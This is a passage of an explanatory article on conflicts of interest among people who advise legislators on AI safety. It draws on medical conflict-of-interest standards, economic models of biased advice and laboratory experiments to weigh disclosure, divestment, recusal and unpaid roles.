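# Do disclosure and divestment neutralize conflicts of interest in AI safety advice to legislators?

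## Conflicts of interest in AI safety advice and four ways of dealing with them

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as owning shares, could bias someone's judgment in a duty to others. People who advise legislators on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often have one. Few legislators can judge for themselves how dangerous a new AI model is or what a testing rule would achieve, so they ask people who work in the field. Many of those people own part of an AI company, sell safety services, or depend on donors who care how the law turns out. Critics usually ask such advisers to disclose the interest, sell it, stay out of the decision, or work for no pay. Medicine, finance and the courts have long experience with these remedies. Their experience differs by remedy, and a remedy's effect on the advice can differ from its effect on people's trust in that advice.

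### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report, defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is a duty, such as a doctor's duty to patients or an adviser's duty to give a legislature sound advice. The secondary interest may be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Most such interests are legitimate within limits. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and to regulate fairly, and the chapter states explicitly that money is not necessarily more corrupting than the other interests.

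An adviser can have a conflict of interest without giving in to it, so saying that someone has one is "a judgment about the situation", in the chapter's words, and not a charge of misconduct. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) uses a definition that includes past and expected interests as well as current ones, so it can cover an adviser who sold shares last month or hopes for a job next year.

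The National Academies argue that outsiders can seldom establish anyone's motives, that most people who depend on expert advice cannot check it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side. These are reasons to consider advisers' finances, though advisers often say people should look only at their record or their advice. They all apply to AI safety, where a legislator may have to vote years before anyone learns whether a warning was right.

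Some conflicts are worse than others. An interest is more likely to influence advice when it is more valuable, when the relationship is longer and closer, and when the adviser has more discretion. The possible harm grows with the number of people affected and shrinks when someone independent reviews the work. A conflict is more serious, for example, when the adviser drafts the definitions in an AI bill, because the adviser has wide discretion, the definitions affect a whole industry and its customers, and the legislator may have nobody on staff who can check the draft.

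It is hard to measure how often a conflict of interest leads to bias, even in medicine. Lima and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which 45% of clinical guidelines reported a financial conflict. A 2020 review found that favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely where there was a conflict, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data are compatible with no effect. Treating a conflict as proof of bad advice therefore goes beyond the evidence.

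### Why honest experts are affected

Most advisers with a conflict of interest are not lying. Most clinicians with such a conflict assume they can resist any influence by their own effort, as Sah (2023) observes in *How Should the US Federal Government Oversee Clinicians’ Relationships With Industry?*, but psychologists have good evidence that they can't.

The mechanism is motivated reasoning, in which people demand less evidence for conclusions they would like to reach. Dana's *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest* cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's formula that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one.

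Dana describes a 1992 experiment in which George Loewenstein and colleagues gave subjects the depositions and police reports from a real lawsuit, made each of them plaintiff or defendant, and had them bargain over a settlement. They bargained for real money, and the pot shrank the longer they took. Before bargaining, each subject privately predicted what a neutral judge would award, and the experimenters paid for accuracy. Plaintiffs still predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did. Pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle, and failing to settle cost both of them money. In a 1995 follow-up, Linda Babcock and colleagues told subjects which side they were on only after they had read the file. Their predictions were then more like those of a neutral party, and more pairs settled.

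So the interest seems to bias people while they read the evidence. If that carries over to policy advice, an adviser who spent years reading the AI safety literature as a shareholder may still have a biased view of it after selling the shares.

The bias also depends on there being more than one defensible answer. Dana reports another study, by van Avermaet, in which subjects divided pay between themselves and an absent partner. Subjects who had worked twice as long as the partner and finished twice as much took, on average, twice as much money as they left for the partner. Those who were ahead on only one measure still took more than half, and those who were behind on both split the money about equally. Nearly everyone shared, but on average people chose whichever principle of fairness paid them best. In AI safety, an honest adviser can defend very different answers, because experts have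 no agreed way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or how far a given audit would lower it.

Knowing about self-serving bias does little to reduce it. When Babcock's team taught subjects about the bias, the subjects mostly learned to see it in their opponents. In a 2001 survey of medical residents, 61% said that drug promotions did not influence their own practice, but 16% believed the same of other physicians.

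### The interests of people who advise on AI safety

Six kinds of interest come up repeatedly.

- Shares in an AI developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts "IPO hopefuls" (people looking forward to the share sale) among the company's factions. An employee with equity who briefs a legislator has a personal stake in what the law does to the share price.
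- A company that sells audits or safety tools. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend auditing protocols for AI companies and standards for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells both services, and two of the three co-founded it and hold equity. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who co-founded the testing company Gray Swan, faced questions about a similar interest.
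- Consulting work and advisory posts. According to Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), one of the four trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board runs a leading national security think tank.
- Donor funding. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI.
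- Future jobs. Beaty (2026), in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, follows officials who moved from government to the AI industry. Someone still in office who hopes to make the same move has an expected interest.
- Commitment to a cause. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter urging the US Senate to set binding safety standards. The signatories need not own a single share. But a group that exists to warn of a danger would find it costly to conclude that the danger is small.

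### Which way the bias runs

A legislator who learns that an adviser owns shares in an AI developer still has to work out in which direction owning them would bias the advice, and industry observers give opposite answers.

Many critics think that warnings of danger serve the large developers. Much of the cost of complying with safety rules (lawyers, evaluators, documentation, security) is about the same for a small firm as for a large one. A company with billions in revenue can absorb that cost, but a start-up may not be able to. The problem is greatest for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers cannot monitor or recall the copies, so a rule that requires monitoring comes close to a ban. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big US developers are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese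 open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026), published by the Chinese state-run newspaper, makes the same case from recent events. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading laboratories to slow down. Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. The reporters note that these companies meanwhile kept expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. The Chinese government has a stake in the answer, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. American critics also point to money. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political spending committee, and quotes the former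 diplomat James Andrew Lewis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, adds that Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed the far weaker SB 53, and has since pitched its own bill to Congress.

These critics fear regulatory capture, which *Brainrot* (2026) defines as the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of particular groups. This can happen without anyone inventing a danger, because staff who sincerely fear AI could, by ordinary motivated reasoning, come to find the dangers that call for rules their employer can afford the most convincing.

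The opposite view draws on the history of the tobacco, asbestos and oil industries. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, recall that asbestos companies were among the first to notice that the material damaged lungs, and that Exxon-Mobil made remarkably accurate climate forecasts from the late 1970s. These companies kept quiet because no remedy would have preserved their profits. Technology companies can conceal harms even more easily, since they hold nearly all the data on their own products. In the paper's most telling example, Meta accepted a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1) when its researchers measured benefits to users' well-being, while studies of possible harm to the 2020 election, done in collaboration with Meta, used stricter corrections. One of these studies found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump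 among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, and the researchers reported no significant effect. A company can also get favorable findings without any misconduct, by funding sincere researchers whose views already suit it.

AI companies have clear reasons to follow this pattern. *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Su, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta and Palantir joined Nvidia in that warning to policymakers in July 2026. In KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), venture capitalists and founders welcome the White House's hands-off approach. Even Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus that any safety incident, "whether actual or perceived", could badly damage the business, and that the rules it advocates could slow its growth relative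 to competitors (both passages quoted in Lansing). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to make the company sound normal.

The prospectus is weak evidence for either side, because companies list every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The line about slower growth therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic is making a sacrifice, and the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", highlighted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), doesn't prove that the company is exaggerating. The rest of the evidence is about motive, timing and the record of other industries, and none of it compares the recommendations of advisers who hold shares with those of advisers who don't.

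Both views are probably right about different companies and rules. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and stands to lose from limits on open-weight models, while a company that sells access to a closed model could gain from the same limits. Shareholders in either firm would have a conflict of interest over a bill imposing those limits, but their interests would be opposed. Conflicts of interest may also bias which dangers get discussed. *Brainrot* argues that corporate priorities shape what counts as a safety risk, and that deskilling and addiction are neglected as a result.

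This is a problem for discounting, which means giving advice less weight because the adviser may be biased. A reader who does not know the direction of a bias cannot correct for it. Gekker and colleagues make the direction clear by listing the recommendations that match Irregular's services and stating that adopting them could expand its market. A legislator learns far less from a disclosure that an adviser owns shares in an AI company.

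### The four remedies

Each remedy changes a different part of the adviser's situation.

| Remedy | What the adviser does | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tells the recipient of the advice, or the public, about the interest | The information | The interest, the role and the pay |
| Divestment | Sells, gives away or forgoes the financial interest | The interest | The role, and any friendships, reputation or convictions |
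| Recusal | Takes no part in the decision or advice that the interest touches | The role | The interest |
| Unpaid role | Holds the position for no pay or a token sum | The pay | Any equity and outside income |

People criticized for a conflict of interest tend to offer several remedies at once. Sah discusses a fictional Dr M, who chairs a commission that advises the US government on diabetes care and takes speaking fees from a company with a diabetes drug. Dr M tells critics that the audience knew about the relationship and that the sum was small, and offers to return the money. Sah commends the offer but still concludes that Dr M should leave the commission. On this view, disclosure only identifies a conflict so that an institution can decide what to do about it. Small sums can also be a problem, because even a free lunch is known to affect physicians' decisions, and a small gift attracts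 less scrutiny than a large one.

An unpaid role is the easiest of the four to misread, because someone can advise a government for a dollar a year while holding equity that vests (becomes theirs to keep) over the same period.

Unlike disclosure, recusal and divestment may drive away the people who know most. Institutions therefore sometimes grant a waiver, which is official permission to take part despite the conflict. The National Academies accept this in exceptional cases, such as when a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery can help make an early trial safer. Defenders of industry experts in AI policy can make the same argument, because the companies that build the most advanced models hold much of the knowledge about them.

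### Less bias, calibrated trust and higher trust

People who say that a remedy "works" may mean any of three things. The remedy may make the advice less biased, bringing it closer to what the adviser would have said without the interest. It may make trust better calibrated, so that people trust advice more when it is more reliable. Or it may simply increase trust.

Disclosure can raise trust in advisers and still fail. Suppose a legislator hears from two advisers, one who is right nine times in ten and another who is right five times in ten. The legislator can't tell them apart and believes each about seven times in ten. If both then file disclosure forms, and their candour leads the legislator to believe each of them nine times in ten, the legislator now relies far too much on the weaker adviser. Suppose instead that the forms help the legislator tell the two apart, so that belief in the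 better adviser rises to nine in ten and belief in the weaker one falls to five. The legislator is then much better off, although average trust is unchanged.

Both kinds of error happen in practice. Sah reports that some people trust a physician more after a disclosure, because they take industry ties as a sign of expertise, and that others trust the physician less even when the advice is demonstrably good. The National Academies count public confidence among the purposes of conflict-of-interest rules, but add that people "must have good reason to trust" the decisions they rely on. Higher trust is welcome when an adviser has nothing to disclose.

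Trust is also the easiest of these outcomes to measure, since researchers can ask people about it. To measure bias, researchers need to know what the right advice would have been. They can design a laboratory experiment so that they know this, but they seldom know it in AI policy.

A legislator's trust can become well calibrated even if the advice stays as biased as before. If an adviser always reports twice the true risk and the legislator knows it, the legislator can halve the figure to recover the true one. But this requires knowing both the size and the direction of the bias, and an adviser who expects the halving has a reason to report four times the true risk instead.

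## What formal models of biased advice predict

Disclosure can change both what the adviser says and how much of it the legislator believes. Simple models can show which effect is larger under different assumptions.

### Bias minus discount

Suppose a legislator asks what share of advanced AI models would fail a proposed safety test, and the true answer is 40%. The adviser owns a company that sells such tests and reports 40% plus a bias, b. The legislator subtracts a discount, d, in case the adviser is overstating the problem. The legislator's remaining error is b − d.

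Suppose the true figure is 40%. Without disclosure, the adviser overstates it by 10 points (b) and reports 50%. The legislator subtracts 3 points (d) and settles on 47%, an error of 7 points. A new rule then makes the adviser disclose the company. The legislator becomes warier and subtracts 7 points, but the adviser now reports 55%, so the legislator settles on 48% and the error grows to 8 points.

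Disclosure hurts when the bias grows by more than the discount. If b₀ and d₀ are the bias and discount without disclosure, and b₁ and d₁ are their values with it, this condition is b₁ − d₁ > b₀ − d₀, or equivalently b₁ − b₀ > d₁ − d₀. Here the bias grew by 5 points and the discount by 4.

The condition assumes that the legislator subtracts too little. Subtracting too much is also an error, so the general comparison uses the absolute value of b − d. If an adviser has a conflict of interest but gives unbiased advice (b = 0), and disclosure leads the legislator to subtract 7 points, disclosure has created an error of 7 points. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) found in experiments that disclosure may hurt people in this situation. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) observe that much earlier research conflated having a conflict of interest with giving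 biased advice.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) accept in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure would probably work if advisers and recipients were perfectly rational and informed. Recipients would discount the advice by exactly the amount of its bias (d = b), and advisers who wanted their advice to count would have a reason to avoid conflicts. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives three conditions for this. Recipients must be able to estimate how much the interest has influenced the advice, they must be able to correct for that influence, and the disclosure must not cause other harm that they fail to correct.

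Loewenstein and colleagues ask why an adviser who profits from bias and feels no restraint wouldn't exaggerate as much as possible from the start, which would leave b no room to rise. The answer has to be that most advisers do feel some restraint. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this restraint as a cost of lying and finds that senders still inflate their claims. Disclosure can then raise b through strategic exaggeration, where the adviser overstates to offset the expected discount, or through moral licensing, where the adviser feels freer to mislead someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) includes both in a conceptual model of when disclosure backfires.

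Strategic exaggeration alone can't produce the backfire if the adviser predicts the discount correctly. An adviser who foresees the 4 extra points of discount and offsets them exactly will report 54%, and the error stays at 7 points. The extra point in the example must come from moral licensing or from an adviser who overestimates the legislator's discount. In Cain's main experiment, advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the recipient knew about the conflict of interest.

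More biased advice does not always lead readers to make larger errors, though. *Truth and Deception* (2026) includes a model in which only the sender knows how much he or she gains from a favourable report. When readers are less certain about that gain, they respond less to the report, so the sender benefits less from inflating it and the average bias is smaller. Telling readers about the gain would therefore raise the average bias, but they can still end up better informed because they are rational and correct for the bias. Whether disclosure hurts depends on whether real legislators can also make that correction.

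### When the direction of the bias is unknown

In the example, the legislator knew that the adviser would gain from a high number. If an adviser owns shares in an AI developer, the direction of the bias is harder to infer, because observers disagree about whether such a company gains or loses when legislators take the dangers seriously.

Suppose a shareholder reports that 40% of models would fail, and the legislator learns that owning the shares shifts the shareholder's estimates by 10 points, but not which way. The true figure is then either 30% or 50%. If both are equally likely, the legislator's best estimate is still 40%, as it was before the disclosure, so the legislator has become less certain without becoming more accurate. If disclosure also makes the shareholder exaggerate more, so that the shift grows from 10 to 15 points, the possible figures become 25% and 55%, and the best estimate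 is still 40%.

Knowing the probable direction of the bias removes only part of the error. If a bias of b points runs upward with probability p, the best correction is to subtract (2p − 1)b. With a 10-point bias, a legislator who is 80% sure it runs upward should subtract 6 points, which reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 10 points to 8. Subtracting the full 10 points doubles the error to 20 if the bias actually runs downward.

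The added doubt is still useful. A legislator who took the 40% as neutral was too confident, and knowing that the answer could be 30% or 50% lets them write a rule that works in both cases. Disclosure has improved the calibration of their trust but not the estimate itself.

This calculation assumes that the legislator had no view beforehand. A legislator who had one would now give it more weight, which helps only if the view was any good. Cain expects disclosure to make people's estimates more scattered because they fall back on poor private information. The legislator could ask a second expert, but *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) shows that one expert can be better than two when the decision maker is worried enough about extreme bias and can't tell which experts have it.

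### Why advice becomes vaguer as interests diverge

So far the bias has been a fixed number. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) let the adviser choose what to say and the recipient choose how to interpret it, each anticipating the other. Later economists call this setting "cheap talk", meaning that the adviser can make any statement without direct penalty and nobody can check it.

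In a model of the safety test, every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the outset. The adviser learns the true rate and wants the legislator to act as if it were 10 percentage points higher. Both judge an error by its square, so missing their preferred figure by 20 points is four times as bad as missing it by 10. The legislator knows all this except the true rate.

The adviser cannot report exact figures and have the legislator believe them. If the legislator took each figure at face value, the adviser would add 10 points. If the legislator then subtracted 10, the adviser would add 20, and so on. Crawford and Sobel prove that the only stable outcome is a vague one, in which the adviser in effect reports an interval that contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

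With a bias of 10 points, the adviser can credibly say only "low", meaning below 30%, or "high", meaning above it. The legislator then acts on the middle of the interval, 15% or 65%. The boundary is at 30% because an adviser who knows that the true rate is exactly 30% would like the legislator to act on 40%, which is 25 points from both 15% and 65%, and so is indifferent between the two answers. Below 30% the adviser prefers to say "low", and above it "high", so the adviser has no reason to misreport which side of the boundary the rate is on.

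A smaller bias allows more intervals. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) restates the payoff formula for this version of the model, which can be used to calculate the legislator's typical error.

| Adviser's bias | Most intervals the adviser can convey | Legislator's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exact figures | 0 points |
| 2 points | 5 | 8 points |
| 5 points | 3 | 13 points |
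| 10 points | 2 | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | 1 (the advice conveys nothing) | 29 points |

In this model, biased advice leaves the legislator with less information, though it doesn't mislead the legislator on average. The lost information hurts the adviser too. With a bias of 10 points, the legislator's action typically misses the adviser's preferred figure by 20 points, compared with 10 if the legislator knew the truth. Even a selfish adviser might therefore want to be believable.

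Whether a legislator can correct for an adviser's known bias depends on how simple the question is. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study decisions with many possible actions and much that the decision maker doesn't know. They find an equilibrium in which the expert gets exactly the outcome he or she would have chosen with full authority. A recommendation for one option there reveals little about the neighbouring options, so a legislator who knows about the bias still can't tell how to adjust for it. A draft AI bill, with dozens of definitions and thresholds, looks more like this than like a choice of a single percentage. If so, disclosing the interest may do little to limit the adviser's influence over the draft.

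### When disclosure makes both sides worse off

Crawford and Sobel assume that the recipient knows the adviser's bias, so their model describes a conflict that the adviser has already disclosed. In *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) compare this with the case where the adviser keeps the bias private, and find that in many cases both the adviser and the recipient do better without disclosure.

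The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the adviser's bias is 10 points, equally likely to be upward or downward, and the legislator doesn't know which. The legislator can then take the adviser's figure at face value. When the adviser says 40%, the truth is 30% or 50%, so 40% is the best guess. An adviser with an upward bias who knows that the truth is 30% wants the legislator to act on 40%, so he reports 40% and has no reason to exaggerate further. (Near 0% and 100%, the advisers' reports bunch together at 10% and 90%.) The legislator's typical error is about 9 points.

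If a rule now forces the adviser to reveal an upward bias, the legislator will want to subtract 10 points from every figure, and the adviser will want to add more. The adviser can then convey only "low" or "high" rather than a precise figure, and the typical error rises to 18 points. The adviser is also worse off, because before the rule the legislator took exactly the action the adviser wanted in most cases.

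The result depends on several assumptions. As *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) describes it, the adviser knows the truth perfectly, the legislator can check nothing, the direction of the bias is unknown, and its size is not too large. The 2008 result also covers advisers whose biases differ only in size, where secrecy mainly lets the more biased ones communicate more precisely. An earlier working paper, *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (Li, 2003), finds that when the direction is unknown, disclosure never benefits either side, and that the decision maker does best when upward and downward biases are evenly balanced. The case for secrecy is weaker if nearly all the experts who testify on a bill lean the same way.

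Li and Liu themselves change two of the assumptions. Their expert can stay silent but cannot lie, and may not know the answer. Disclosing the bias then makes it harder for a well-informed expert to conceal the truth by staying silent. But when an expert with a known upward bias says nothing, the decision maker suspects that the truth is low, which is a mistake if the expert simply didn't know. Disclosure does harm when the bias is small and the expert is unlikely to be informed, and it helps otherwise. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) also studies experts who can withhold information but not lie. It shows that when the decision maker doesn't know the direction of their bias, some experts can get exactly the decision they want.

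The case for disclosure is therefore stronger when a company's scientist reports the results of a test the company ran than when an adviser estimates the chance of a catastrophe. The scientist knows the results, and an outsider could in principle check the records. The adviser may not know the true chance, and nobody can check the estimate in time.

Leaving disclosure to the adviser doesn't avoid the problem. In a model by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, experts state their own bias before they advise, and they can lie about it. A lone expert never reveals it truthfully in any equilibrium where the advice matters, but two experts competing for the same job sometimes do, because neither wants to lose it.

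### Divestment as a costly signal

Selling or giving up a stake removes the interest. It may also be a costly signal to the legislator, which is economists' term for an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would lose too much by doing it.

Divestment can show a legislator whether an adviser is sincere, meaning that the adviser believes the advice and wants the legislator to act on it. This works when giving up the stake costs more than an insincere adviser would pay to be believed, but less than a sincere one would. For example, if divesting costs $1 million, and a sincere adviser would pay up to $1.5 million to be believed but an insincere one only up to $600,000, then only the sincere adviser divests.

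The signal fails if the stake is too small or too large. Both advisers would give up $200,000, so divesting that amount doesn't show which of them is sincere. If the stake is $3 million, neither would give it up, so a legislator who treats every adviser with a large holding as insincere will be wrong about some of them.

S also differs from the value of the shares. An adviser who sells $1 million of shares at the market price keeps the proceeds and loses only the tax and any gains the shares might have made. Giving the shares away, or leaving before equity vests, costs far more. A million dollars also matters less to a billionaire than to a junior researcher.

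W is likely to be low when an insincere adviser wants to be believed only to raise the share price, because selling the shares removes that reason. It may be high when the adviser also hopes for a government post, a book contract or a grant. The separation therefore assumes that the legislator has some idea of the adviser's other interests. Firms use the idea commercially. *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2017) mentions the retailer Best Buy, which advertises that its sales staff earn no commission.

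The condition W < S < V does not depend on whether the adviser is right. V measures how much the adviser wants to be believed, and a sincerely mistaken adviser may want that as much as a correct one. Giving up a fortune over the dangers of AI shows strong conviction, but conviction can itself bias how a person reads the evidence.

Divestment can leave a legislator worse off, even though it improves the advice, if the legislator forgets that some bias remains. Suppose an adviser's bias is 10 points, 6 from owning shares and 4 from conviction, and the legislator has been subtracting 7, leaving an error of 3. The adviser gives up the shares, and the bias falls to 4. If the legislator is so impressed that they stop discounting the advice, the error rises to 4. To gain from the divestment, the legislator has to reduce the discount without eliminating it.

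### Statements against interest

An adviser can also send a costly signal by saying something that would hurt their own finances. The same condition applies, but S is now what the adviser expects to lose by making the statement. If nobody is likely to act on the statement, S is close to zero, so an insincere adviser could make it too.

Chung and Harbaugh calculate how much weight such a statement should get. In their model, an expert knows which of two products is better for a client, who can also buy neither. Suppose the products are otherwise alike, the expert earns $150 on product A and $100 on product B, and the expert feels no reluctance to lie. In equilibrium, the expert recommends A whenever it is better and half the time when B is better. (This fraction is the ratio of the two commissions minus one, here 1.5 − 1.) If each product is equally likely to be better, a recommendation of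 A is right two times in three, while a recommendation of B is always right. Clients accept recommendations of A two-thirds as often as recommendations of B, which exactly offsets A's higher commission.

In Chung and Harbaugh's model, advice against the expert's interest is fully believable, but only because the client knows which product pays the expert more. When the client merely suspects a bias towards A, even an unbiased expert has a reason to recommend B when A is better, in order to look unbiased. Subjects in their experiment did this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosing the direction of the interest can therefore improve the advice of unbiased experts in this setting, which is the opposite of what Li and Madarász find. The results differ partly because the client faces a different choice. Chung and Harbaugh's client picks one of two products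 or neither, so whether the expert earns anything depends on credibility. In the cheap-talk model, the recipient picks a point on a scale and can adjust it to correct for a known bias.

People disagree about which way a financial stake in an AI company biases safety advice, so a shareholder's warning that advanced models are dangerous could be a statement against interest or a sales pitch. Reasonable legislators who disagree about which it is should give the same warning different weight.

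Credibility gained this way can also carry over to later statements. Cain cites research in which managers who gave bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least in the short term. An adviser who expects to testify many times might therefore concede something minor early and use the credibility later, when more is at stake.

A long record of advice does not necessarily make an expert credible. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) models an expert who learns more over time and advises citizens who don't know the expert's bias. Citizens distrust an expert who keeps giving the same advice, because that looks like bias, but they also distrust one who revises it, because that suggests the expert knew little to begin with. An AI researcher who becomes less worried after years of warnings may therefore seem more honest to a legislator but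 less knowledgeable.

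## Laboratory experiments: how disclosure changes the adviser

In the models, disclosure does harm when it raises the adviser's bias by more than it raises the recipient's discount. Experiments can test whether that happens with real people. Most have used simple estimation tasks, such as guessing the value of a jar of coins or the price of a house.

### The coin-jar experiment

In 2005 Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student was either an adviser or an estimator throughout. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to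 each estimator.

Estimators earned more the closer they came to the truth, up to $5 for a guess within 50 cents. About a third of the advisers were paid on the same scale. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator overshot, from $1 for a small overestimate to $5.50 for one of more than $5. For about half of these advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. All advisers also wrote down a private best guess, earning up to $2 for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they said.

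The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation gives the results in full:

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
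| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. The gap between suggestion and guess, which shows how much estimators discounted the advice, grew by only $2.47, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Estimators made larger errors and earned less, while advisers earned more.

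Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth by accident. With disclosure, the average guess was only two cents from the true average, but individual guesses were still further off than without disclosure because they were more scattered.

Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Only the advisers saw tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. Each adviser and estimator stayed paired for four rounds, and advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict gave figures about $31,000 above their private estimates without disclosure and $52,000 above them with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more when the conflict was disclosed, by about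 $26,000 instead of $11,000. The discount was still too small, and their pay fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. Announcing the true price after the second and third rounds didn't help them.

Cain attributes the weak discounting largely to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have seen, even when they know they should ignore it. In a separate test, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from a person trying to push their estimate up, others that the person was trying to push it down, and others that the figure was random. The figure strongly affected the estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference.

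### How well the finding has held up

Several repetitions have found the same effect on advisers. In 2019 Sah repeated the main adviser experiment from the 2011 paper by Cain and colleagues and again found that advice was more biased with disclosure, but found little or no sign that recipients' estimates became less accurate.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same effect in a different task. They showed 97 advisers a large grid of dots and told them that exactly 409 were filled. The people they advised saw only a corner of the grid. Advisers earned $5 if the other person guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Advisers overstated the number by an average of 29 dots without disclosure and 92 with it.

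Stoll (2020), in *Unintended Effects of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, preregistered a version of the house-price task and ran it on computers in Mainz, aiming for 240 participants. All of them were advisers, and the people they thought they were advising did not exist. The results did not support the prediction that disclosure increases bias. An increase appeared only when Stoll pulled extreme answers in to a set distance from the median. The coin-jar researchers had also dealt with extreme answers, dropping one adviser's suggestions of 1 cent and $4,000. A few people exaggerate wildly in tasks like these, so the size of the average effect depends partly on how researchers treat their answers.

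### Moral licensing or strategic exaggeration

The coin-jar experiments do not show whether moral licensing or strategic exaggeration led advisers to exaggerate more. The difference matters for policy because strategic advisers should become more moderate if extreme advice no longer benefits them, while advisers who feel licensed to exaggerate might respond to a reminder of their duty to the recipient.

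Cain and colleagues examined the two mechanisms in the first two of their four 2011 studies and argue that both contribute. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes one of their studies, in which advisers rated how ethical it would be to give a figure outside the range that contained the true number of jelly beans in a jar. Questions like this help separate the two mechanisms, because expecting advice to be discounted makes exaggeration more useful but gives no reason to think it more ethical.

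The broader theory of moral licensing, on which a good deed frees people to behave worse afterwards, has replicated poorly. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated a 2009 study in which people who had written about their own good traits gave less to charity. None of the attempts, which had 105, 150 and 940 participants, found the effect. These failures weaken one explanation of the coin-jar result but not the result itself. The licence in the coin-jar experiment also comes from the recipient having been warned, rather than from the adviser having done something good.

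### Reputation, penalties and professional norms

Advisers in the coin-jar experiment lost nothing by giving bad advice. They were anonymous, and an estimator who felt cheated could neither punish them nor switch to another adviser. Later researchers changed these conditions, and some found that disclosure then improved the advice.

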